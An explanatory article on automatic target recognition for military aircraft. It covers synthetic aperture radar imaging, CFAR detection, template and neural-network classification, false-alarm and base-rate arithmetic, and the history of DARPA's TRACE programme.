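# Automatic target recognition for pilots and the reliability of military computer vision

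## What is automatic target recognition, and why do pilots want it?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects in data from a radar, an infrared camera or a video camera and assigns each one to a class, such as tank, truck or missile launcher. Air forces want it mainly because some targets move. A missile launcher on a truck chassis may be many kilometres from where a satellite last photographed it, so somebody has to find it again and confirm what it is just before an attack. A pilot who does this by eye has to fly within reach of the air defences around the launcher. *Target Recognition and Adaption in Contested Environments*, a summary of a finished programme (TRACE) at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, calls this risk to the aircraft extreme. Radar can image the same ground from a much safer distance, but DARPA says that both people and machines raise far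 too many false alarms when they read radar images.

Test flights in 1995 give an idea of the distances. The US Air Force flew an aircraft toward a real Scud-B launcher, a Soviet truck that carries and fires a ballistic missile, parked on a range in Florida. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), describes the flight plan. The crew collected radar images between 40 and 10 nautical miles (74 and 19 km) from the launcher, then descended from 17,000 to 10,000 feet and recorded infrared images until they passed over it. All the infrared images therefore came from the part of the approach that a pilot in a war would most want to avoid.

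The 1991 Gulf War had already shown how hard the job is. Iraq fired Scuds from mobile launchers, mostly at night, and a launcher could drive off within three to five minutes of firing. PBS Frontline's *Weapons* reprints findings from the Gulf War Air Power Survey, an American study published in 1993. Strike aircraft crews saw 42 launches but found the launcher well enough to release weapons in only eight cases. Aircrews reported destroying around eighty launchers, but the survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of the objects they hit, and perhaps all, appear to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other things that looked like Scud launchers in radar and infrared. A recognition system can also make both mistakes, missing real targets and identifying other objects as targets.

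### What the sensors show and miss

The relevant radar, synthetic aperture radar (SAR), combines the echoes that an aircraft collects along a stretch of its flight path into one image, with much finer detail than the antenna could deliver from a single position. It works by day or night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the reasons people find these images hard to read. Brightness depends on how strongly a surface reflects microwaves back towards the antenna, so a truck may appear as a handful of bright points with no visible cab or wheels. Interference between echoes covers the image with a grain called speckle, and tall objects appear to lean towards the radar.

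See and colleagues measured how well people cope with this. Twelve volunteers with no operational radar experience looked at the Florida images at a resolution of about four feet, which made the 43-foot launcher roughly ten pixels long. Every image contained the launcher, and the volunteers had to click on it. Without help from software, they found it in 95% of the images from open ground, 80% of those with vehicles along a treeline and 63% of those with vehicles among scattered pines, although none of the vehicles was under cover. The average time for a correct answer rose from 3.2 seconds on open ground to 8.4 seconds among the pines. The test was easier than a real search in one respect, because most places a pilot searches hold no launcher, but experienced radar operators might have done better.

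Simulated images let researchers vary the scene more freely. *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998) describes an experiment in which ten operators judged 1,560 simulated images, some with a launcher and some without. The operators did worse when the launcher stood head-on or tail-on to the radar than when it stood at an angle or side-on. They also did worse in heavy clutter, which is anything that returns a signal but is not a target, such as trees, buildings and civilian vehicles.

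An infrared camera records heat, so it works in the dark, and a hot engine stands out. But according to the textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures*, much of a vehicle can be nearly the same temperature as the ground behind it and fade into the background. Ordinary video is the easiest for people to read, and it shows movement, but it needs light and clear air. Camouflage paint breaks up a vehicle's outline in video, and a dark vehicle seen from above tends to blend in with the shadows. With SAR, it is hard to tell which part of the radar return belongs to the vehicle when the vehicle is in a treeline.

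*Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty, 2005), a study for the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, reports that users of the Global Hawk reconnaissance drone asked for visible-light images on clear days, infrared on clear nights, and synthetic aperture radar (SAR) only when no other sensor could collect images. SAR copes best with bad weather, but its images were the ones analysts least wanted to read, which is a large part of the case for having software read them.

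### From an image to a named vehicle

An ATR system first detects possible targets, then classifies them. In radar images, the software usually screens the whole scene for candidates before it examines any of them closely. Classes can range from coarse to fine, as in "large vehicle", "missile launcher" and "Scud-B launcher", and military users often call classification at the fine end "identification". For each object, the system reports at least its location, the class or classes assigned to it and the estimated probability of each class.

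Even when a system classifies a vehicle correctly, the pilot may not know whose side it is on, because two armies may drive the same tank and a launcher may belong to an ally. Combat identification is the wider task of deciding both what an object is and whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral. A pilot needs more than the shape of a vehicle in an image to do this.

Older systems mostly compared each candidate with stored examples of how a target looks from many angles. Newer ones usually rely on a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers start with image patches that people have labelled "launcher", "tank", "truck" and so on. The network computes a score for every class, a training program measures how far the scores are from the correct label, and the program then shifts each weight slightly in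 the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the network can score patches that were not in the collection. A last step usually turns the raw scores z into confidence scores between 0 and 1:

confidence in class k = e^(z_k) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j)

Suppose a patch gets raw scores of 4 for launcher, 2 for tank and 1 for truck. The formula gives about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. These shares always add up to one (apart from rounding), so the system has to classify even a combine harvester as some mixture of launcher, tank and truck, unless the developers have added a class for everything else. It may even label the harvester a launcher with high confidence. A share of 0.84 means the answer is right 84% of the time only if the system has good calibration, which is the match between its stated confidence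 and how often it is right.

### Three uses

The consequences of a wrong answer depend on how the software is used. It can point a person to places worth a closer look, which engineers call cueing. It can propose an identification for a person to approve or reject. It can also guide a weapon to an object without further approval. See and colleagues separated cueing from recognition in 1997, and they expected near-term systems to assist aircrew, not replace them. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (*Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026) similarly distinguish between current military systems that process intelligence, those that nominate targets for a human decision, and weapons that carry out an engagement by themselves. They warn that a criticism of one does not always apply to another.

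A false cue wastes some time, but a false identification can lead to deaths if the person accepts it, and when a weapon acts without approval, nobody can catch the error. Dougherty concluded in 2005 that ATR could aid but not replace the judgement of pilots and image analysts, and that it was not ready to release weapons autonomously. He was less concerned about using software in the last seconds of a weapon's flight to help it home in on a target that a person has already chosen.

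Conditions for such software are also harder in a cockpit than at an analyst's desk. Dougherty lists little time, small displays, a heavy workload and weaker sensors than those on reconnaissance aircraft, and the crew is legally responsible for following the rules of engagement. The study still predicted that ATR would help pilots find ground targets if the search area was small.

Some of the processing has since moved on board. Airframer's *Radar autonomy and AI feature in West Coast test* (2025) reports a flight in which a Lockheed Martin SAR system detected and classified ships in near real time, and distinguished hostile vessels from civilian craft using local processing alone. Lockheed Martin ran this demonstration itself, over water, without the trees and parked lorries found on land. For a pilot looking for vehicles on land, the most important uses are still cueing and proposing identifications,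 with a person making the decision.

### How often is a report right?

Engineers describe a detector's performance with two numbers. Detection probability is the share of real targets that the system reports. The false-alarm rate is how often the system reports a target where there is none. This rate must be stated with a unit, because some tests count false alarms per image, others per square kilometre or per non-target object examined.

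The two numbers rise and fall together because both depend on the same threshold. The system gives every object a score and reports those that score above the threshold. Dougherty illustrates this with a rule that tries to pick the boys out of a group of boys and girls by height alone. With the threshold at 6 feet 3 inches, the rule finds 5% of the boys and picks no girls by mistake. At 6 feet 1 inch, it finds 20% of the boys and wrongly picks 1% of the girls. A threshold low enough to find 99% of the boys also wrongly picks 90% of the girls. Plotting these pairs for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve, so getting more detections for the same number of false alarms requires a better sensor, better software or an easier scene. Dougherty calls a claim that gives only one of the two numbers "meaningless".

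The same study gives measured values for SAR systems of its day at a resolution of 0.3 metres. With a threshold low enough to find 90% of the targets, clutter produced about one false alarm per square kilometre. A stricter threshold cut this to about 0.02 but found only 50% of the targets. Over a search area of 100 square kilometres, the stricter threshold would reduce false alarms from about 100 to about 2, but it would miss half of the launchers.

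To judge how far to trust a particular report, a pilot needs the base rate as well as these two numbers. The base rate is the share of objects in the scene that really are targets. In a hypothetical area with 1,000 vehicles, 10 are launchers. The system reports 90% of the launchers and wrongly reports 5% of the other vehicles as launchers.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
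| In the area | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Reported as launchers | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| Not reported | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |

Of the roughly 59 reports, 9 are right, or some 15%. The other vehicles outnumber the launchers by 99 to 1, so even a small rate of error among them swamps the correct reports. If b is the base rate, d the detection probability and f the false-alarm rate per non-target vehicle, then

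share of reports that are right = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The 5% false-alarm rate in this example is also optimistic. In the tests that Dougherty reports, systems set to find 90% of targets also labelled half of the non-target objects they examined as targets. Among non-target vehicles of about the right size, they mislabelled 90%. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, the software would produce 9 correct reports and 495 wrong ones from the 1,000 vehicles. This overstates the errors to expect in ordinary traffic, because the tests used vehicles meant to be confusing and a small car is easier to rule out. The software tested is also two decades old. But the calculation shows the reason for the study's strong caution about using ATR around civilian or friendly vehicles.

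For nine in ten reports to be correct in the hypothetical area, with the detection probability still at 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. A higher base rate also helps, without better software. If other intelligence leads the crew to an area where 100 of the 1,000 vehicles are launchers, the system with the original 5% false-alarm rate produces 90 correct reports and 45 false ones, so two thirds of its reports are correct. Dougherty similarly argues that, for attack aircraft, few false alarms are likely once a person has chosen the target and narrowed the search to a small area, so the crew can use a low threshold that catches nearly every real target.

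## How does a machine find and name a vehicle in a radar image?

A system that searches 100 square kilometres for a few launchers has to discard almost everything the radar collects. Many of its mistakes, both the vehicles it discards and the other objects it keeps, result from the way the radar forms its image.

### How the radar forms the image

Unlike a camera, which sorts light by direction, a synthetic aperture radar sorts echoes by distance and by position along the flight path, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR)?* The radar calculates the distance, called range, from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. It can separate two objects only if their echoes don't overlap, so fine detail requires a very short pulse, about two billionths of a second for objects 0.3 metres apart. Because a pulse that short would need an impractically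 powerful transmitter, most radars send a longer pulse that covers a wide band of frequencies, and a computer compresses the echo afterwards.

Position along the flight path is harder to measure, because a narrow beam needs a large antenna. At radar wavelengths, even moderate detail often calls for an antenna several hundred metres long. The aircraft instead collects echoes while it flies that distance, and the computer combines them as if one long antenna had received them all. The length L of this stretch, the synthetic aperture, is roughly

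L = λR / (2δ)

where λ is the wavelength, R the range and δ the finest detail wanted. With a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres and a detail of 0.3 metres, the aircraft has to fly about 520 metres to image a vehicle 10 kilometres away, and about 2.1 kilometres to image one 40 kilometres away. The radar can thus keep the same detail at long range, as long as the echoes are strong enough and the aircraft flies further for each image.

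The calculation assumes an exact record of the aircraft's path and a scene in which nothing moves. Doerry and Bickel (2024), in *Notes on Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Quality*, describe what happens when either assumption fails. Errors in the recorded path blur the image, although software can estimate much of the blur from the data and remove it. A vehicle driving parallel to the flight path leaves a smear, while one driving towards the radar appears displaced by roughly the range times the vehicle's speed divided by the aircraft's speed. At a range of 10 kilometres and an aircraft speed of 200 metres per second, a truck approaching at 5 metres per second appears about 250 metres from the road it is on. The methods in this section are therefore mainly for stationary vehicles.

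### Why it looks unlike a photograph

Speckle arises because one cell of the image may contain many small reflectors, such as blades of grass and stones, and the radar receives the sum of their echoes. The echoes reinforce each other in some cells and cancel in others, so a uniform meadow appears as a random mix of bright and dark cells. A stronger transmitter does not change this pattern, but averaging several images taken from slightly different positions smooths it. Doerry and Bickel show this in a simulation where a faint target becomes visible as more images are averaged.

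Height also distorts the image. The top of a mast is closer to an airborne radar than its base, so the radar places it nearer, an effect called layover. Younis (2021) describes layover as an inversion of the image geometry and notes a milder effect, in which slopes facing the radar appear compressed. A tall object also casts a shadow, an area behind it that returns no signal because the pulse cannot reach it. The size of both layover and shadow depends on the grazing angle, the angle between the radar's line of sight and the ground. For a truck 3 metres high, simple geometry gives a shadow of 17 metres and a layover of about half a metre at a grazing angle of 10 degrees. At 45 degrees, both are 3 metres. Airborne radars seem to do best between about 10 and 45 degrees, according to Doerry and Bickel, who call this range anecdotal.

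Many of a vehicle's bright points come from places where flat surfaces meet at right angles and send the pulse straight back. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) traces the brightest return in images of an American M35 truck to a corner of the cargo bed, where two walls meet the floor. When the truck turns a little, a different corner may face the radar. Zhou and colleagues note that even a small change in viewing angle can alter which points dominate, so two images of the same truck may differ more than images of two different trucks seen from the same side.

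Some bright points do not correspond to any part of the vehicle. One radar image in the report by Doerry and Bickel shows a tank with three gun barrels, although the tank had only one. The other two were echoes that had bounced off the ground once or twice on their way between the barrel and the radar. Software that counts or measures parts has to allow for these extra echoes.

### Finding candidates

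Recognition systems generally begin with a quick detection stage that removes most of the data. Dudgeon and Lacoss (1993) explain in *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* that comparing every spot in the image with every known vehicle at every angle tends to take a prohibitive amount of processing. Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built the best-known system of this kind. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) describes its three stages: prescreening, discrimination and classification.

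The prescreener searches the whole image for spots that are much brighter than their surroundings. A single fixed threshold would not work, because a wood returns more power than a meadow. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, if a fixed threshold gives each cell a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, doubling the average clutter power raises that chance to one in a thousand.

A constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detector sets the threshold for each cell according to the clutter nearby. It averages the power in neighbouring cells and reports the central cell if its power exceeds this local mean by a certain factor. A ring of unused guard cells separates the tested cell from the cells being averaged, because the echo of a large vehicle would otherwise leak into the average and raise the threshold.

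The right factor follows from the statistics of speckle. When a cell contains many small reflectors, its power follows an exponential distribution, in which the chance of exceeding k times the true mean is e^(−k). If the detector had the true mean, a false-alarm probability of one in a million would call for k = 13.8. It has only an estimate from N cells, which may by chance be too low. Purdue University's *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR) Detection* averages over all the values that the estimate could take and arrives at

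P = (1 + k/N)^(−N)

where P is the false-alarm probability per cell. Solving for k gives the threshold:

threshold = local mean × N(P^(−1/N) − 1)

The true clutter power does not appear in the formula for P, so the false-alarm rate stays the same in a dark meadow and a bright wood. With N = 32 and P = one in a million, the factor is about 17.3. With only eight neighbours it rises to about 37, because fewer neighbours give a poorer estimate of the clutter power, which requires a wider margin.

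A higher threshold makes the detector miss more targets. The Purdue notes also give a formula for the detection probability when the target's echo fluctuates in the same way as the clutter. If the echo is on average 100 times as strong as the clutter, the detector finds the target 84% of the time with 32 neighbours and 70% of the time with eight. If the echo is only ten times as strong, the detector finds the target 22% of the time even with 32 neighbours.

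An image of 100 square kilometres with one cell per square metre has 100 million cells. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the detector produces about 100 false detections in that image, even if the area holds no target. The later stages are meant to remove false detections by using more than brightness.

Real ground is also less regular than the formula assumes. Lincoln Laboratory used a variant that estimates the spread of the clutter as well as its mean. It subtracts the mean of 80 surrounding cells from the tested cell, divides by their standard deviation and compares the result with a fixed threshold. Novak and colleagues acknowledge that even this variant does not hold the false-alarm rate constant, because clutter in sharp images rarely has the distribution the method requires. When the threshold was set low enough to catch most vehicles, their prescreener passed on about 30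 false alarms per square kilometre.

A detector can also miss a target because a stronger one is nearby. MathWorks' *Constant False-Alarm Rate (CFAR) Detectors*, the documentation of a commercial software package, simulates two targets four cells apart, with 9 and 81 times the average noise power. The stronger target lies among the ten cells that set the threshold for the weaker one, and it raises their average from about 1 to about 9 times the noise power. The detector found the weaker target in none of 100,000 trials, while a version that uses a middle-ranked cell instead of the average found it in 58% of them. Vehicles parked close together could hide one another in the same way.

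The edge of a wood also causes problems, because some of the neighbouring cells lie among the trees and others in the field. A smaller window would avoid the mixture but would give a less reliable estimate. Zhou and colleagues describe several decades of refinements and conclude that no single statistical model handles abrupt changes at the edges of cities, in crowded harbours or in mountains.

### Discarding trees and buildings

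The prescreener groups neighbouring bright cells together and cuts out a patch around each group, about 37 metres on a side in the 1993 system. The discriminator receives only these patches, so it can process them at full detail. It first slides and rotates a vehicle-sized rectangle over the patch until the rectangle encloses as much radar energy as possible, which gives the object's position and orientation. It then measures how the energy is distributed.

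Novak and colleagues used three measurements. One is how much the brightness varies inside the rectangle, since it usually varies more for vehicles than for vegetation. Another is the share of the total power that comes from the brightest 5% of the cells, which is larger for a vehicle with a few corners that reflect strongly than for a bush.

The remaining measurement, fractal dimension, measures whether the bright points are scattered or form lines and blocks. The software marks the 50 brightest pixels and counts how many two-by-two-pixel squares it needs to cover them. In one example, it needed 41 squares to cover the scattered bright pixels of a tree and 21 to cover those of a house roof. The dimension is the base-2 logarithm of 50 divided by this count, or 0.29 for the tree and 1.25 for the roof.

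The discriminator combines the measurements into one number for how much the object differs from typical vehicles, and rejects objects that differ too much. In *Discriminating Targets from Clutter*, Kreithen, Halversen and Owirka compared fifteen measurements to find the best set. Combining different scores can also remove many more false alarms than using one. In the 1997 system, one score alone reduced false alarms from 30 to 21 per square kilometre, and a second score alone reduced them to 12, with 95% of vehicles still detected. Using both reduced them to about one, but detection fell to 90%. Novak and colleagues explain that the two scores were almost uncorrelated, so an object that passed one by chance often failed the other.

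Most trees fail these checks, but buildings and bridges have straight edges and strong corners, as vehicles do, and most passed in 1993. To reject them, the classifier in both Lincoln systems compares each remaining object with stored images of known vehicles and discards it if nothing matches well enough. Otherwise it assigns the class with the best match. The 1997 system then passed the class, a confidence value, the image patch and the best-matching stored images to human analysts. Its developers wanted two analysts and a supervisor to produce a target report within five minutes, a job that had taken seven analysts and a supervisor about half an hour.

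The table gives the results of the two tests after each stage.

| After this stage | False alarms per km², 1993 | Camouflaged vehicles remaining, 1993 | False alarms per km², 1997 | Test vehicles remaining, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescreening | 30 | 82% | 30 | 95% |
| Discrimination | 3 | 75% | about 1 | 90% |
| Classification | 0.3 | 70% | about 0.1 | 80% |

Each stage removes most of the false alarms that reach it and also loses some vehicles, which no later stage can recover. The 1993 system kept every vehicle without camouflage, but the developers had used those same vehicles to set its thresholds, so the camouflaged vehicles are a fairer test. The system correctly named 85% of the camouflaged vehicles that passed all three stages, or about 60% of all the camouflaged vehicles.

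The false-alarm rates at the bottom of the table are based on very few objects. The 1993 test covered 5 square kilometres of clutter, so 0.3 per square kilometre means one or two false alarms. In 1997 there were three in 30 square kilometres. A search of a different town or forest could easily give a rate several times as high.

Performance depends on the radar as well as the software. The 1993 radar sent and received both horizontal and vertical waves, and combining the channels reduced speckle. When Novak and colleagues repeated the test with only horizontal waves, at the same false-alarm rates, the share of camouflaged vehicles that passed all three stages fell from 70% to 24%.

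### Matching stored images

The Lincoln classifiers used templates, which are averaged radar images of a known vehicle from a known direction. The 1997 system had 72 templates for each of ten vehicle types, one for every five degrees of rotation. The software computed the average squared difference between each template's pixels and the object's, then identified the object as the vehicle in the template with the smallest difference. If the best match was poor, the system reported the object as unknown.

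Novak and colleagues tested this on eight vehicles; none of the templates came from these vehicles. Six were of types in the library. The other two, an HMMWV (a light utility vehicle) and an M35 truck, were not, so the correct answer for them was "unknown". The classifier was right 93.9% of the time at a resolution of 0.3 metres, 84.1% at 0.5 metres and 45.4% at one metre. Sharpening the one-metre images with extra processing raised that last figure to 73.4%.

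The errors show where template matching is weak. One of the T-72 tanks carried fuel drums on the back, and even at the finest resolution the classifier reported it as unknown in 39 of 255 images. Another T-72, which lacked the side skirts of the tank used for the templates, was reported as unknown in only 4 of 251 images. The errors on the HMMWV, which was not in the library, were more serious. At half-metre resolution, the classifier identified it as an armoured vehicle, gun or other military type from the library in 183 of 244 images, most often as the M113 personnel carrier. A civilian pickup truck would also be absent from such a library, and the method does not guarantee that it would match every template badly.

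Template matching needs measured images of every vehicle from every relevant direction, which are hard to get for an opponent's equipment. It also takes a lot of computation. Comparing one object with ten vehicle types in 72 orientations, with the image shifted to 625 positions each time, requires 450,000 comparisons. A rough first pass on unsharpened images, which narrowed the choice to five types and 18 orientations, made the 1997 classifier about thirty times faster but reduced its accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Computers have become much faster since, but the number of templates also grows. Novak and colleagues warned in 1993 that covering different heights and directions of view would require an unwieldy number of them. With ten viewing heights and four arrangements of turret and equipment, for example, 72 templates per vehicle become 2,880.

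### Predicting the return from a 3D model

A computer can also calculate how a vehicle should appear in a radar image. Engineers build a three-dimensional model of the vehicle, and a program works out which surfaces would send the pulse back and how strongly. It can do this for angles from which no aircraft has imaged the vehicle, and for a tank with its turret turned. Verbout (1993), in *Improving a Template-Based Classifier in a SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, generated flat templates from a 3D model of the target in this way. Other systems compare lists of bright points, each with a position and reflector type, instead of whole images.

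This requires fewer measured images but more accurate models. The models have to capture details such as the corner where two walls meet the floor of the M35's cargo bed, which produces the bed's brightest return. A load of crates in the bed would remove that return. The program also has to calculate echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground, like those that created the tank's false gun barrels, and these vary with soil and slope. Each prediction takes far more computing than looking up a stored image, although engineers can do much of this work before a mission.

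According to Zhou and colleagues, methods based on bright points are limited in how well they can describe complicated targets, need complex matching and depend heavily on good data. However, a person can check the reasoning behind their results. If the software reports a launcher because it found three strong corners with certain distances between them, an engineer can compare those distances with those on the real vehicle.

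### Learning the features from examples

Most current classifiers use convolutional neural networks. The first layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image and computes how strongly each spot resembles the pattern in each filter. The next layer does the same with the results, so later layers respond to larger arrangements of bright points and shadow. The filters are set by training rather than by a designer. Training adjusts their numbers together with the rest of the network's weights, so the features the network uses depend on what separated the classes in the training images.

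Networks classify vehicles very accurately on the usual benchmark, a set of American radar measurements from the 1990s called MSTAR. Zhou and colleagues list an accuracy of 90% for an older learning method in 2001, 99.13% for a convolutional network in 2016 and 99.95% for a network from 2025. These scores are little evidence of how well a network would search a landscape, because the benchmark consists of small patches that already have a vehicle in the middle. The network does not have to find the vehicle or reject other objects, such as barns.

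A network needs many labelled images, and labelling radar images takes experts. Developers often start with a network trained on ordinary photographs and then adjust it for radar, although photographs contain no speckle or layover. Larger radar data sets are now appearing. ATRNet-STAR, a Chinese data set from 2026, holds 194,324 images of 40 types of vehicle, compared with 14,557 images of ten types in MSTAR.

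Training a network takes the most computation. Once the weights are fixed, classifying a patch takes the same number of calculations however many training images there were, whereas a template library gets slower to search as it grows. That number can still be too large for a small aircraft or satellite. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) removed the less useful parts of several networks and ran the rest on a reconfigurable chip. The networks became up to 18 times smaller, and the chip classified images up to 6.4 times faster than a graphics processor while using up to 33 times less energy. They report that convolutional networks remain the most widely used design for this task, partly because transformers, a newer design that relates every part of an image to every other part, need more computing and more labelled examples.

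A network can fail without an obvious sign. It may rely on a pattern in its training images that does not hold elsewhere, such as the ground on which one type of vehicle happened to stand. It also has no built-in way to answer "unknown". A template system does, and it shows which stored image it matched, so an analyst can compare that image with the new one.

### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

In the newest systems, a single network often performs all three stages, taking in a large image and returning a box and a class for each target. Some designs start from a dense grid of preset boxes and adjust those that seem to contain something. Others predict the centre or outline of each target directly. A network that first proposes regions and then examines each one tends to be more accurate than a single-pass network, but it is slower, so a single-pass network suits a cockpit better.

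MaDiNet, one of the 2025 detectors that Zhou and colleagues compare, treats detection as removing noise. It starts with inaccurate boxes and corrects them step by step to match the targets. It scores 99.0% and 97.6% on two collections of ship images and 90.8% on a collection of aircraft images. The score, mean average precision, combines missed targets and false alarms over all confidence thresholds. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

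None of the six collections in this comparison is a test of finding vehicles on land. Five contain only ships or only aircraft, and the sixth mixes the two with bridges and oil tanks. A ship on open water has a much plainer background than a launcher beside a wood, so the 99% cannot be assumed to hold for a pilot's search. The collections that show vehicles in wide scenes are small. SIVED, from 2023, has 1,044 images with about 12,000 vehicles, while one of the ship collections has almost 40,000 images. The overlap rule is also lenient, and the scores are hard to check because few developers publish their code.

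Newer systems still use the older methods. One recent detector turns the output of a CFAR detector into a map of likely target locations and feeds it to the network along with the image. Another, CFARnet, is trained to keep its false-alarm rate constant. Researchers now also use 3D models to generate training images. GeoDiff-SAR II takes a vehicle's shape and strongest reflectors from a 3D model and generates images for angles missing from the measured data. These images may fill gaps in a collection, but Zhou and colleagues caution that simulated and measured radar images still differ enough to limit what a network can learn from the simulated ones.

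### Infrared and video

The same sequence of finding candidates and then naming them also works for infrared and video. A radar image gives a vehicle's size in metres directly, but a camera measures direction and not distance, so a vehicle looks smaller as the range grows. In a camera with 640 pixels across a two-degree field of view, a tank 7 metres long, seen from the side, covers about 13 pixels at 10 kilometres and about six at 20. To tell a large vehicle far away from a small one nearby, the software needs the range from another source, such as a laser or the aircraft's height and a map.

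Infrared detectors can detect spots that contrast with their surroundings, much as a CFAR detector does, but the contrast can change sign. A parked truck may be warmer than the grass in the afternoon and colder before dawn. Which parts are hot depends on how the vehicle has been used. An engine stays hot for a while after it stops, so a template from a vehicle that has been driving may not fit one that has stood all night. In radar, a truck looks much the same at noon and midnight if it stands in the same position on similar ground.

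A general-purpose network needs less adjustment for ordinary video than for radar, because video images resemble the photographs on which developers train such networks. However, sunlight changes the colours and moves the shadows in video during the day. A radar supplies its own illumination, so its shadows always point away from it.

Software can follow an object through many frames of video and combine the scores, which reduces the effect of a single bad frame. But successive frames are very similar, so a branch that hides the front of a truck in one frame probably hides it in the next twenty, and averaging the scores does little to correct the error.

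## What did DARPA's TRACE programme try to build, and what is known of the result?

By 2015 the American military had paid for about 30 years of research on recognising targets in radar images, but few of the resulting systems were in wide use on combat aircraft, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA TRACE program using advanced algorithms, embedded computing for radar target recognition* (2015). DARPA set up Target Recognition and Adaption in Contested Environments (TRACE) to change that. Its call for proposals, DARPA-BAA-15-09, ran from the start of December 2014 to 29 January 2015. *DOD*, a notice to researchers at Technion, an Israeli university, gives the terms as 42 months of work with no funding limit. The call excluded research that would mainly refine existing methods.

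DARPA blamed the poor record partly on opponents, who can hide launchers among decoys (fake targets) and ordinary traffic, and partly on false alarms from both people and software. It also objected that existing programs needed larger and more powerful computers than a combat aircraft carries. The armed forces therefore either sent the radar data to a ground station or ran a much weaker version of the program on board.

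Sending radar images to a ground station can take too long. An image covering 100 square kilometres at a resolution of 0.3 metres has about 1.1 billion pixels. At one byte per pixel, without compression, a 10-megabit-per-second radio link needs about 15 minutes to send it, by which time a launcher like those of 1991 could be long gone. If the software runs beside the radar, the aircraft only has to send a short list of suspected launchers and their positions, or nothing if the list is for the pilot.

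According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, TRACE aimed to recognise targets using low-power aircraft computers, raise few false alarms in complex scenes, and learn new targets quickly from little measured data. The work was to end with a flight in which the system identified targets in real time. DARPA limited the task to stationary ground targets and to radar images with a resolution of one foot (0.3 metres), at which Lincoln Laboratory's template classifier had been most accurate.

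### Why the goals conflict

A computer on an aircraft shares electricity, cooling and space with everything else on board, and the computers in older aircraft also have little memory. Developers can reduce the computing resources a neural network needs by removing some of its weights or by storing each number with fewer digits. Dbouk, Geng and colleagues (2020) use the second method in *Low-complexity Fixed-point Convolutional Neural Networks for Automatic Target Recognition*. They point out that the system has to run continuously and in real time on an aircraft with limited resources, without losing accuracy.

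Extra checks that remove false alarms also take computing time, and shortcuts can reduce accuracy, as the rough first pass did in Lincoln Laboratory's 1997 system.

Decoys make false alarms harder to avoid. Raising the threshold removes many false alarms caused by trees and barns, which tend to score low. A good decoy is designed to score high, so a threshold strict enough to exclude it may also exclude real launchers. The software has to find some difference between decoys and launchers that shows up in a radar image.

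Learning from little data is difficult because a vehicle's appearance in radar changes so much with the viewing angle. An air force may have thousands of images of its own trucks but few or none of an opponent's newest launcher. A 3D model could supply the missing images, but its builders may know the vehicle only from photographs.

The conflict between this goal and a low false-alarm rate is probably the hardest to avoid. To recognise a launcher from a few examples, the software has to accept vehicles that differ from them in load, turret position or viewing angle, but it also has to treat small differences as important if it is to reject decoys and lorries. The 1997 classifier made both kinds of mistake. It missed some of the T-72 tanks that carried fuel drums and accepted some of the utility vehicles, which were not in its library. Looser matching would have recovered some of the tanks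 but let in even more of the utility vehicles.

The three goals are still compatible. Better features can separate launchers from lorries more clearly, which reduces both kinds of error, and a better chip can run a larger network on the same power. DARPA's officials expected progress from recent advances in machine learning, mobile processors and the modelling of radar signatures, the patterns that particular vehicles produce in radar. Later work suggests they were right about computing. The ARMOR study of 2026, for example, shrank several networks to fit a reconfigurable chip. There is much less public evidence on decoys and scarce data.

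### The prototype

In July 2015 the Air Force Research Laboratory, acting for DARPA, awarded a $6 million contract to Deep Learning Analytics, a company in Arlington, Virginia. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, the company would first develop the recognition software and design a low-power system to run it, and in a second phase improve the software and demonstrate it in flight.

The company's founder, John Kaufhold, filed a provisional patent application for the idea in July 2014, before DARPA issued its call. The patent, Kaufhold (2018), *Systems and Methods for Recognizing Objects in Radar Imagery*, covers a neural network that runs on the aircraft beside the radar. A detector discards patches of background and passes the rest to one or more recognisers, which label them. The patent also lists ways to adapt networks to radar, including data augmentation, which means training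 on altered copies of existing images. It cites the TRACE call, but it covers many possible designs, and the prototype may have used only some of them.

The company showed its prototype at the Pentagon in May 2016, nine months into the contract. Defense Daily's *Deep Learning Analytics Develops DARPA Deep Machine Learning Prototype* reports that the prototype ran on an NVIDIA TX1, a small processor that anyone could buy, and handled about 200 frames per second. Kaufhold put its power use at 10 to 20 watts, which he called roughly ten times better than older equipment. He said pilots had to steer a joystick and zoom in to find a target, and were "in another county" by the time they decided.

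The time needed to search an area at 200 frames per second depends on the size of a frame, which Defense Daily does not give. If each frame covered a patch 37 metres on a side, as in Lincoln Laboratory's 1993 system, searching 100 square kilometres would take about 73,000 frames and six minutes, during which an aircraft at 200 metres per second would fly 73 kilometres. If a detector first reduced the area to 3,000 suspicious spots, about as many as the 1993 prescreener would have passed on, the network would need 15 seconds and the aircraft would fly 3 kilometres. A fast first-stage detector therefore matters at least as much as the chip. John Gorman, who managed TRACE at DARPA, also spoke in 2016 of new algorithms to locate potential targets faster (Warwick and DiMascio, 2016, *Machine Learning Key To Automatic Target Recognition*).

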